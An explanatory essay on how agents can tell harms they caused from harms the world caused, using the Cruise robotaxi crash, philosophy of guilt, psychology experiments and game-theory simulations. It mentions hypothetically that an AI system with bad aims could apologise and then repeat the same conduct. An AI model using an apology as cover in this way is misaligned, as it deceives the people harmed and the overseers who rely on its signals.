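# How AI agents can tell harm they caused from harm the world caused

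## How an agent can ask whether it caused a harm

Causal attribution is the judgement of how far an agent's own action, rather than something else, produced an outcome. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and can learn from the results, whether a person, a robot or a program. After a harm, this judgement determines what the agent learns. If the agent blames itself for something its surroundings did, it will learn to avoid actions that didn't cause the harm, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep repeating the action that did. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how agents make this judgement and where they go wrong.

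### The collision at 5th and Market

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan driven by a human. Both cars pulled away when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She got past the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her for about 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

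The fullest account is in Cruise (2024), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that includes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent timed events from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
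| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi, at 18.4 mph, is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends its first braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
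| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, having reached 7.7 mph |

The car restarted because its software misjudged where on the car the impact had occurred. The software chose its response by the type of collision, making an emergency stop for some and pulling over out of traffic for others. It located an impact using the tracks of nearby objects from the instant before. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light, leaving only one raised leg visible, bent out towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a defect notice to the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise conceded that its system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and commanded a pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended,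 but the map also mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software commanded more movement. Exponent found no evidence of a broken part or a software fault.

To work out what harm the robotaxi caused, we have to consider her injuries separately. The Nissan's blow was environment-caused harm, meaning harm to which the agent's action made no causal difference. The dragging was self-caused harm, because the agent's action made a causal difference to it, whatever else contributed. Cruise told the regulator that with updated software the car "would have remained stationary", in which case it would not have dragged her. How much the dragging added to her injuries is less certain. The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023), which withdrew Cruise's permit, that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who reread the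 published investigation for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries severely worse. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, which supports Koopman's view.

It is harder to say whether the robotaxi caused the first impact. Exponent's engineers thought that the impact "may not have been avoidable", and that a reasonable human driver, who needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard he expects, would probably have hit the pedestrian too. They also calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had received a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed. Koopman emphasizes that figure because the industry sells driverless cars partly on their reaction times. He adds that the car had kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed its lane, because the software predicted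 that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The answer depends on the baseline, which is the alternative course of events we compare with the actual one. The robotaxi probably made no difference to whether the first impact happened if the alternative is a careful human driver, but it did if the alternative is a machine that brakes the moment a person lands in front of it.

In the study of learning, a prediction error is the difference between what an agent expected and what it observed. The wheels of a working car turn together when it moves straight ahead, but during the pullover the left rear wheel fell out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a sign of impaired control and stopped the car, which according to Koopman might otherwise have dragged the trapped woman for up to 100 feet. An attribution is the agent's judgement, often a probability, of how far its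 own action caused the outcome. The software detected the error but didn't attribute it correctly, since it stopped the car without identifying a trapped person as the reason.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, such as the rule that called for a pullover after a side impact. A world model is what an agent has learned about how its surroundings behave, such as that a pedestrian walking steadily will keep walking. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to an outcome, good or bad. Knowing only that a pedestrian was injured helps little with this, because the learner cannot tell whether to change the acceleration towards the crosswalk, the late braking or the restart.

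Cruise's managers made their own judgment that night about what had caused the harm. Early press stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The managers had video of the Nissan's impact within minutes, and they tried to correct the stories. According to the investigation that Cruise filed, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters just after midnight saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The team did not yet know that this was false. By morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her, but the company still left this out of its written report to the federal regulator. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge over that report.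 GM has since stopped funding the robotaxis, as ABC News reported in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded that the accident would never have occurred but for the Nissan's hit-and-run driver, and that this was "only part of the story". The claim about the driver is true, but it gives nobody a reason to change the robotaxi. While Cruise concentrated on the driver's role, cars with the same pullover rule kept carrying passengers. The company paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit, and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November.

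### Cause, responsibility, blame and guilt

Much of the dispute over the accident mixed up questions that have separate answers. The simplest test of whether an agent caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without its action. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, removing any single vote doesn't change the result, so by this test none of the eleven voters elected her. Computer scientists have developed more precise definitions of an actual cause, the cause of one particular event, partly to deal with such cases.

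Responsibility comes in degrees. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures a voter's responsibility for an election result as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's vote became decisive. In a 6–5 victory, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

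Blame also depends on what the agent knew. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) defines the degree of blame, roughly, as the agent's average responsibility across the situations it thinks it may be in, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose a driver believes there is a one in ten chance that somebody is lying under his car. If he pulled away and somebody was there, he would be fully responsible for the injury. His degree of blame for pulling away is therefore 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If he had been certain that somebody was there, it would be 1.

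How much blame the robotaxi's software gets depends heavily on whose knowledge is used in the calculation. The software placed the woman beside the car, and judged on that information, it deserves little blame for the restart. Yet one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop, and Exponent's engineers thought that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. If the software's score is low, we then have to ask about the blame of the people who let a car restart with such poor information about what was under it.

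Blame also depends on what else the agent could have done and how burdensome that would have been. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) builds on a definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which blame rises with the probability of harm that the chosen action added compared with an alternative. Blame falls if the alternative would have been burdensome, and a separate number sets how much that burden counts as an excuse. The robotaxi's alternative was to wait, which would have blocked a lane. Cruise's cars had already angered the public by blocking lanes, and Koopman can imagine that anger pushing the designers to make the cars clear the road quickly. But remote staff had a connection to the car within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have blocked the lane only briefly and excused very little.

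If the psychologists are right, people make similar distinctions in ordinary moral judgement. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes three of their models. In Weiner's, people first decide whether the person or the situation produced the outcome, and judge responsibility later. In Shaver's, a mitigating fact can lower blame without reducing responsibility. The model by Malle and colleagues specifies which information affects blame at which point. A social role can also make somebody responsible for a result she never intended, which is one reason a company is held responsible for its cars.

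Guilt is a state of the agent, not a finding about what it did. In people it is a feeling, but in a machine the word can refer only to a functional signal that marks a harm as the machine's own and steers later behaviour away from repeating it. Guilt and blame can each easily occur without the other. Some wrongdoers feel no guilt, while a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own may be haunted by it, a state the philosopher Bernard Williams named agent-regret.

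### Two ways of getting it wrong

Reduce the causal question to yes or no, and the agent's answer can meet the facts in four ways.

| | The agent accepts the harm as its own | The agent puts the harm down to the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Its action made a difference** | Correct: it changes what it did | Moral blind spot: it does the same again |
| **Its action made no difference** | False guilt: it gives up something harmless | Correct: it keeps its habits and learns of a hazard |

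False guilt is treating environment-caused harm as self-caused, though the term doesn't imply that a machine feels anything. A robotaxi would show false guilt if it learned from the Nissan's collision never to drive alongside another car. A moral blind spot is treating self-caused harm as environment-caused, or failing to register it. The robotaxi's restart was a failure to register harm, since its software had no record of the dragging and so did not attribute it to the Nissan. Cruise's managers came closer to treating self-caused harm as environment-caused.

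Many harms have joint causes, so the yes-or-no split is a simplification. San Francisco police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian. The dragging might not have happened without the Nissan's blow, the hidden position of her body, the mislabelled map or the pullover rule. Under the definitions used here, such a harm counts as self-caused because the agent's action made a difference to it. But a "yes" doesn't distinguish an agent that did nearly everything from one that supplied one small condition among many. The table is still useful for sorting mistakes, provided the agent asks the question about each part of the harm separately.

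### From evidence to a verdict

An agent seldom knows which row of the table it is in. It has evidence, and the evidence yields a probability. Suppose a warehouse robot backs out of an aisle and a shelf comes down behind it. Robots caused one in five of the earlier collapses of this sort, so before any inspection the chance that this robot caused the harm is 0.2. Its bump sensor then turns out to have recorded a contact. The sensor does so in 90 per cent of the collapses that a robot causes, and in 10 per cent of the others, when falling stock happens to hit it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

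(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Robots cause 20 of every 100 collapses, and the sensor records a contact in 18 of those 20. It also records a contact in 8 of the other 80. So robots cause 18 of the 26 collapses with a recorded contact.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the designers had set it at 0.02 because their robot hardly ever hits anything, the same sensor reading would have raised it only to about 0.16. The only other factor is how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other, here nine times. A reading that would look much the same either way should barely change the probability. The robotaxi's lidar detected only a raised leg out to the side, which is weak evidence that the rest of the person was there too.

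A probability of 0.69 is still not a verdict. Whether the robot should accept the blame depends on what each mistake would cost. Call the probability that it caused the harm *p*, the cost of false guilt *F* and the cost of a blind spot *B*, and let correct answers cost nothing. If the robot accepts the blame, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it rejects the blame, the expected cost is *p* × *B*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *B*, which rearranges to

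*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*).

The threshold is the severity of false guilt divided by the combined severity of false guilt and a blind spot. When a blind spot is four times as bad as false guilt, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the robot at 0.69 should accept the blame. It should also accept when the two are equally bad, because the threshold is then 0.5. If false guilt were three times as bad as a blind spot, the threshold would be 0.75 and the robot should decline on the same evidence. The robot that started from 0.02 declines even when the threshold is 0.2.

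A low threshold makes an agent accept blame for many harms it didn't cause. If the threshold is 0.2 and the agent's probabilities are accurate, it did not cause about four in five of the harms whose probability falls just above the threshold. Designers might well think this is right for a machine that can crush people, but they should consider all the effects of false blame, including that it tends to persist. For example, a robot that stops using an aisle because it wrongly blames itself for a harm there collects no further evidence that the aisle was safe.

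### What to change afterwards

The agent can use the verdict to decide whether to change its policy, but not to settle whether it has anything to learn. Many learning programs store a value for each action and, after each outcome, shift that value by a fraction of the prediction error. Say the robot values reversing out of the aisle at 5, and the shelf then collapses, an outcome worth −5. The prediction error is −10, and a program that shifts values by a tenth of the error lowers the value of reversing to 4. That change is correct if the robot knocked the shelf over. But if a rusted bolt gave way and the shelf would have fallen anyway, reversing is as safe as it was before, and its value should stay at 5.

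The robot should still learn from the rusted bolt. If shelves had fallen by themselves twice in 1,000 trips, its world model should now hold three in 1,001. The robot may then plan routes that leave more room beside old shelving, even though it does not blame itself for the fall. If it had blamed its own reversing, it would have become warier of reversing in every aisle, including those with sound shelves, whereas a better estimate of when shelves fall affects only how it acts around shelves. If a blind spot leads the robot to blame the bolt when it did hit the shelf, it keeps its bad habit and adds a hazard to its world model that does not exist.

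In the robotaxi case, the Nissan hitting the pedestrian played the same role as the rusted bolt. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross its own, but it did not check whether they would hit each other. By Koopman's timeline, the two paths were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact. Even a car that was not at fault could have learned from the crash that a person stranded in the next lane may end up in its own. Cruise estimated that, before its software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* (Fox Business). In August 2026, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane, according to *Man dies after being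 hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026).

The recall addressed the self-caused part of the harm by changing the car's policy so that it stays where it is after a collision like this one. Some of Cruise's staff were less willing to learn from the environment-caused part. Koopman notes that they described something that had already happened as an "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an accident.

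## The blameless lorry driver and machines with a guilt signal

An agent can correctly judge whether it caused a harm and still not know how to respond. In "Moral Luck" (1981), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child. The child ran into the road, and the driver could not have stopped in time. Williams expected the driver to feel something that no spectator would, not even a passenger in the cab, because the driver killed the child. The passenger can wish that the child had lived, but the driver will also wish that he had acted differently, and may want to do something for the parents. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

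He also thought the driver should feel it. Friends will try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, and Williams agreed that they should. But he would have had doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort "too blandly or readily".

Real drivers react much as Williams expected. Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, describes the writer Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he agreed, but he still felt guilty for decades because he had driven down that road and she had died.

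Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams, thought that a blameless driver would feel terrible but had nothing to reproach himself for. Nagel found the case of a driver who is slightly at fault more troubling. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them and he can't stop, while the other has a clear road and gets home. We blame the first driver far more, and he blames himself far more, although they were equally careless. Nagel called this moral luck. We judge people partly by things they don't control, even though most of us believe on reflection that we shouldn't.

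Halpern's definitions separate the luck from the carelessness. Both drivers had the same information when they set off, so they have the same degree of blame. They differ only in their responsibility for a death, which is 1 for the first driver and 0 for the second.

Bad luck can mislead learning programs too. Suppose a program scores an ordinary delivery run as 1 and a run that kills a child as −1,000, and that once in a million runs a child appears too late for anybody to stop. The average score is about 0.999. If the program shifts its values by a tenth of the prediction error, a single death lowers the value of the run from 1 to about −99, and the program stops driving. It correctly attributed the death to its run, but the next run is no more dangerous than the last one was, so correct attribution isn't enough to determine how much the program should change its values.

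### Whether the driver's guilt is false

The lorry driver's guilt isn't false in the causal sense, because the child would be alive if the driver had taken another road. The philosophers disagree about whether a person who feels guilty must also think that he did wrong. If so, the driver mistakenly believes he was at fault, though he did cause the death.

Zhao calls this the received view, and he finds versions of it in John Rawls, Martha Nussbaum and many others. On this view, an emotion represents its object in a certain way. Fear represents a thing as dangerous, so it is fitting to fear a wild rattlesnake but not a toy snake. Guilt represents the person who feels it as having done wrong, even if that person doesn't believe it on reflection. Zhao's mother is afraid of a snake on television even though she knows it can't hurt her. Similarly, a man who has given up the dietary laws he grew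 up with may still feel a twinge of guilt when he orders pork.

A defender of the received view can therefore deal with the lorry driver in two ways. One is to say that he feels agent-regret, which is a different emotion from guilt. Zhao replies that the two feel the same and produce the same wish to compensate the victim, and that drivers in this position usually call what they feel guilt. Williams himself conceded in a later book that agent-regret can be a form of guilt. I​t also doesn't cover people who did nothing at all. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, told a friend he thought he had caused the death by absorbing more than his share of nutrients in the womb. A man whose car overturned on an icy bridge felt guilty after a firefighter fell to his death while trying to reach him. Neither of them was exercising any agency that he could regret. (If the nutrients had nothing to do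 with the twin's death, Elvis's guilt was false in the causal sense as well.)

The other way is to say that the driver does, at some level, think he was at fault. Accidents are often ambiguous, and he may suspect that he should have been going a little slower. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks a decent person would look for grounds to reproach himself, since people are usually quick to excuse themselves. Zhao answers that Elvis could have no such suspicion, because he can't have been careless in the womb.

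Zhao doubts that the thought of fault is like an optical illusion, which persists after we know better. He argues that illusions come from assumptions that are usually reliable, such as that a room which looks rectangular is rectangular. "If I caused it, I was at fault" is not reliable, because we cause many harms innocently, so he thinks our minds are unlikely to rely on it.

This seems to me the weakest step in Zhao's argument, and his own footnote shows why. -->

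People flinch at a garden hose because it looks like a snake. Most snake-shaped things are harmless, but missing a real snake is so much worse than flinching at a hose that the unreliable assumption is worth keeping. The same could be true of guilt. If people who overlook their own faults lose the trust of everyone around them, a mind that suspects itself after every harm it causes may do better than one that waits for proof. This is the rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*) with blind spots weighted heavily, and it would produce much guilt in blameless people.

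In Zhao's own account, guilt represents some part of the self as implicated in something bad, so what a person feels guilty about depends on what he counts as himself. Somebody who identifies only with his will, as a Stoic might, feels guilty only about wrongdoing. Most people also identify with what they do, even by accident, so they can feel guilty about accidents. Some even identify with effects they have on the world without acting, which would explain the cases of Elvis and the man on the bridge. The account also explains why the manager who sent the lorry out that day might feel little guilt, since his part in the death was so indirect.

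This explains how blameless people can feel guilty, but it doesn't establish that they should. Zhao leaves open what really belongs to the self, and if the Stoics are right, the lorry driver's guilt is unfitting. In *Guilt Without Fault*, Helmreich (2025) calls these people faultless injurers. They are hard to treat because they experience their guilt as fitting and don't think they should try to overcome it, even though they know that nobody can criticise them. Some theorists explain this resistance by arguing that such guilt can be reasonable, but Helmreich argues against them.

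Zhao and Helmreich are interpreting the same behaviour. Zhao mentions a woman who killed a motorcyclist after a gleam of light blinded her, and who lost patience with friends who kept telling her it was an accident. He takes her impatience as some evidence that her guilt was fitting, though he admits it is anecdotal. The evidence is weak because people also cling to feelings that are plainly mistaken. She was certainly right that she had killed him, but that doesn't settle how much she should suffer for it. Zhao separates the question of whether guilt is fitting from whether anybody deserves its pain.

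### Actors and observers

Whatever the driver should feel, psychologists can test whether people judge their own accidents more harshly than other people's. In *When my wrongs are worse than yours*, Hirschfeld-Kroen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) had 20 people play a card game in a brain scanner. In some rounds the participant chose between two coloured cards, and in others a second player chose. The participant believed some choices sent a blast of noise into a third player's headphones, and watched that player's reaction on video. The chooser was supposed to work out which cards led to the noise. Participants rated how wrong the choice had been after each round, and how responsible each player was for the noise after the whole game. The researchers could use the ratings of 19 participants.

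| Average rating | Participant chose | Second player chose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness after a noise blast (1 to 4) | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Wrongness after no blast (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Responsibility for the blasts (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 4.16 |

The participants judged themselves more harshly, as Williams would have predicted. The difference was substantial for responsibility but small for wrongness. The test of whether the wrongness difference was specific to harmful outcomes was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), although it was in an online follow-up with written scenarios. Moral luck, in this case whether a blast followed the choice, changed the wrongness ratings about ten times as much as who had made the choice.

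The cards in fact had no effect on the outcomes, which the researchers had shuffled, and the victim was an assistant they had filmed in advance. The participants' self-blame was therefore false guilt, and a convincing story was enough to produce it. Their position also differed somewhat from the lorry driver's, because they were supposed to be learning a pattern and, as Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues acknowledge, might have blamed themselves for not having found it yet.

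The scans suggest that people who cause a harm pay more attention to the victim's pain. Two brain regions that responded when participants heard the noise themselves were more active when they chose for somebody else than when they watched. Regions involved in thinking about intentions were less active, as if participants gave less thought to their own innocence. But this second difference didn't predict who judged themselves more harshly, and 18 usable scans are too few to support a strong theory.

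Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, varied the size of the harm and the participant's share in it separately. Each participant was one of four players who had to judge quickly whether a picture contained more or fewer than 20 dots. If any of them got it wrong, a fifth person supposedly received an electric shock at one of four strengths. The participant saw how strong the shock was, whether he had been wrong, and how many of the others had been wrong. He could then give the victim some of his ten tokens, which were worth half a yuan each. The victim didn't exist, the other players were working for the researchers, and every picture contained exactly 20 dots.

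Afterwards, 42 participants rated the guilt and shame they remembered feeling. Stronger shocks raised guilt more than shame (regression coefficients of 0.74 and 0.23), while a larger share of the responsibility raised shame more than guilt (0.93 and 0.57). Guilt had about twice as much effect as shame on how many tokens the participants gave away.

The formula that best fitted their payments divided the strength of the shock by the number of players who had been wrong. A level-4 shock counted as 4 for a participant who was the only one wrong, and as 1 if all four players were. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility gives the same result. One wrong answer was enough to trigger the shock, so when all four players are wrong, a player's answer becomes decisive only if the other three change theirs. Each player's responsibility is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, and a quarter of 4 is 1. The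 participants seem to have roughly followed the measure without knowing it, though the formula predicted the exact number of tokens in only 31 per cent of decisions, against 9 per cent by chance.

These participants all believed they had made a mistake, so the experiment didn't test whether people feel guilty when they don't think they were at fault. It does suggest that guilt depends heavily on how badly the victim is hurt and leads people to compensate him, and neither of those requires fault.

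### A robot with a guilt value

Engineers have built something like this into machines, without the feeling. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a prototype that used a guilt signal to alter a military robot's behaviour while it was operating. They thought the method could also work elsewhere, such as in the care of elderly people.

The guilt in their design is a number. Before the robot fires, its software estimates how much harm the weapon will do to civilians and their property. After the strike, it compares the estimate with an assessment of the actual damage, and if the damage is worse than expected, the guilt value rises. The designers grouped the robot's weapons by destructive power and gave each group a threshold. Once the guilt value passes a group's threshold, the robot can no longer use those weapons, and at the maximum value it can't use lethal force at all.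 The value never falls during a mission, and only a review afterwards can lower it.

It makes sense to restrict a weapon more when its predictions are going wrong. But the guilt value depends on prediction error, which can't show whose weapon caused the damage. Suppose the robot expects to kill no civilians when it fires at a truck, and an enemy mortar lands in the same street a moment later. The assessment finds three civilians dead, and the guilt value rises even if the mortar killed all three. A later grid-world design built around "moral residue" tries to separate an agent's own hazards from the world's.

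The opposite mistake is more disturbing. If the robot expects to kill three civilians and does kill three, the prediction error is zero and the guilt value doesn't change, even though the robot caused the deaths. The civilians' only protection was the rule governing whether the robot could fire.

### Guilt among software agents

A machine that penalises itself is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so it isn't obvious that guilt could last in a population of competing agents. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2025) simulates such a population. Its agents play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent either cooperates, in which case it loses *c* and its partner gains a larger benefit *b*, or defects and gives nothing. Defecting always scores higher in a single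 round, but two agents that keep cooperating do better than two that keep defecting.

Guilt is a counter that goes up by one when the agent defects, and the agent must give up some of its payoff to bring it down again. Two of the six strategies have no guilt; one always cooperates and the other always defects. The other four begin by defecting, and only some of them then switch to cooperation. Some of the four give up payoff whatever their partner does, which Cimpeanu and colleagues call non-social guilt. The rest have social guilt and give up payoff only if their partner is also doing so for its own defections. Finding this out reduces their payoff further.

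The difference matters a great deal when an agent meets a defector that feels no guilt. The table assumes ten rounds with *b* = 2, *c* = 1, a guilt cost of 3 and free checking on the partner. Its guilty agents are the type that switches to cooperation.

| Pairing | What happens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with social guilt | Both defect once, pay 3, then cooperate for nine rounds | 6 and 6 |
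| Social guilt against a guiltless defector | Both defect for ten rounds and neither pays | 0 and 0 |
| Non-social guilt against a guiltless defector | The guilty agent pays 3, then cooperates for nine rounds and gets nothing back | −12 and 18 |

After playing, agents tend to copy others that scored higher. In a population where everybody meets everybody, non-social guilt died out because defectors exploited it. Social guilt could survive, but only within limits. If the guilt cost is lower than *c*, an agent does better to go on defecting and pay for it than to cooperate. The cost can't be too high either. In a large population, social guilt is more likely to replace guiltless defection than the reverse when

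guilt cost + (rounds + 1) × checking cost < (rounds − 1) × (*b* − *c*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 9, so the guilt cost must be below 9 if checking is free. If checking costs 0.5, the limit falls to 3.5. If checking costs 1, no guilt cost is low enough.

Guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and with *b* = 2, social guilt dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 as long as checking was free or nearly free. In networks where a few agents had many connections, non-social guilt became common when cooperation was valuable enough (*b* = 4). Guilty agents formed clusters there, which protected them from defectors. On the grid with *b* = 4, however, agents that always cooperated often dominated.

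None of these agents has the lorry driver's problem, because Cimpeanu and colleagues left out accidental defections. An agent always knows what it did and always did it on purpose. O'Connor, in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, notes that games of this kind contain players, strategies and payoffs but don't explicitly represent emotions. A habit of accepting a penalty and changing behaviour spreads in the simulation, and calling that habit guilt is an interpretation.

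The Science News article on the simulations, *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, reports two further objections from Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has used game theory to study guilt. The models rest on many assumptions, so a single study can't support strong conclusions, although it can help map where guilt is sustainable. It is also unclear what would count as a verifiable penalty for a real AI system. A chatbot can apologise without losing anything, and a system with bad aims could apologise and then do the same thing again.

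### What a guilt signal can do without fault

Repair is the response to harm that is most plausibly appropriate even when the agent was not at fault. The lorry driver does not have to be proved negligent before he can offer something to the child's parents. Similarly, a delivery robot that swerves to avoid a dog and knocks over a bicycle should report the damage, even if swerving was the right choice. But the robot does need to identify the cause correctly. If it offered compensation for everything broken near it, it would waste its owner's money and help whoever did the damage escape notice.

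Caution is harder to justify, because whether it is warranted depends on how long it lasts. A robotaxi that has just hit somebody should stop and stay where it is, whoever was at fault, because it hasn't yet established what happened or who might be underneath. Stopping to check is the sensible part of Jacobson's advice to look for grounds for self-reproach. A machine can follow that advice by having people inspect its records. If they find that it acted well, the caution should end. Making the change permanent would repeat the mistake of the program that stopped driving after one unavoidable death.

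A guilt signal can also show others how an agent is likely to behave. Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues suggest that people may judge their own accidents harshly because victims can't be sure the harm was unintended. Victims of a machine know even less about what was going on inside it. A blameless machine can honestly signal that it caused the harm and will help to put it right, but a confession of wrongdoing would mislead them. The signal must also be harder to fake than an apology. For example, a robotaxi could automatically send the regulator its camera footage of every injury. This wouldn't be an admission of fault, and it would leave the company less room than Cruise had to choose what to disclose.

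## Why people underestimate the force they use on others

When two children trade blows, each often insists that the other hit harder. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, a short report in *Science* in 2003, Shergill, Bays and colleagues argued that both children may be telling the truth about what they felt. A force feels weaker to the person who produces it, probably because the nervous system predicts the effects of its own movements and discounts them. If so, the body already has a way of distinguishing its own effects from the world's, and an AI agent might be able to use something similar to tell which harms it caused.

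### The branch, the eye and the fly

von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, proposed how the nervous system might do this. Von Holst later illustrated the problem with a tree. If he shook a branch, receptors in his skin and joints responded to his own action. If he rested his hand on a branch that the wind was shaking, the same receptors responded to the wind. He called the first kind of input reafference and the second exafference. The receptors alone can't tell them apart.

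The proposed solution relies on a copy. As Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, explains, every command to the muscles comes with a duplicate called the efference copy. The copy and the reafference cancel each other out, and only the exafference reaches perception. But a command to a muscle doesn't look much like a sensation, so later researchers added a forward model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of the agent's own action. It turns the copied command into an expected sensation. The residual is what is left after subtracting it:

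residual = observation − the forward model's prediction

When an eye turns 10 degrees to the right, the image of the room slides 10 degrees to the left across the retina. The forward model predicts this, so the residual is zero and the room seems to stay still. If the image slides 12 degrees instead, the person sees the room move 2 degrees.

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes the early experiments, which used flies. When a striped cylinder rotates around a fly, the fly turns to keep up with the stripes. When the cylinder is still and the fly turns by itself, the stripes move across its eyes in much the same way, but it makes no correction. The researchers then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. After that, a fly that started to turn by itself went into a spin.

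If movement to the right counts as positive, a normal fly that turns 10 degrees to the right predicts a shift of −10 and observes −10. With its head reversed, it still predicts −10 but observes +10, so the residual is 10 − (−10), or 20. The fly reacts as if the world had moved 20 degrees to the right and turns further right to follow it, which increases the residual.

### Returning a push

Suppose people feel only half the force they produce. Anna presses on Ben's finger with 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. Ben tries to return the same force and stops when his own push feels like 1 newton, so he is actually pressing with 2. Anna then returns 4, Ben 8 and Anna 16. After four replies the force is sixteen times what it was, and both think they have only matched the force they received.

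Shergill and colleagues tried this with six pairs. Each participant rested a left index finger under a lever, and a motor started the exchange by pressing on one of the fingers with 0.25 newtons. The participants then took turns pressing on each other's fingers for three seconds. The researchers told each of them to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. Over eight turns the force rose by an average of 3.2 newtons, or about 38 per cent per turn, and it rose significantly in every pair. At that rate, 1 newton would become about 3.6 after four replies, rather than 16.

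The researchers then tested another 12 people individually. A motor pressed on the participant's left index finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right index finger. Participants consistently pressed too hard. In the control condition, they used a joystick to set the motor's force and were much more accurate. The left finger felt the same kind of push in both cases, so the difference probably came from how participants produced the push. Shergill and colleagues concluded that a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as an external one.

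This second test can't fully explain the first. Pressing directly added about 0.53 newtons to people's answers and made them rise 49 per cent more steeply with the force being matched than using the joystick did. If the joystick answers were exactly right, people would return 1 newton as 0.53 + 1.49 × 1, or about 2. That rule would have taken the pairs from 0.25 to more than 20 newtons within eight turns. The rule may not hold for forces that large, since the test went up only to 2.75 newtons, but the pairs stayed far below 20.

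Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, point out a difference between the two tasks that may account for this. People who press on their own finger feel the push in both fingers, but people who press on someone else feel it only in the pressing finger. When Takagi and colleagues had people feel and return a robot's push with the same finger, they returned too much force if the push was below about 2 newtons and too little if it was above. Exchanges between people should therefore settle near that level. Sixteen pairs, separated by a curtain, started from forces between 2 and 10 newtons, and their pushes converged on roughly 2 to 3. The pairs in the 2003 experiment had started well below that level, so their forces could rise considerably before settling.

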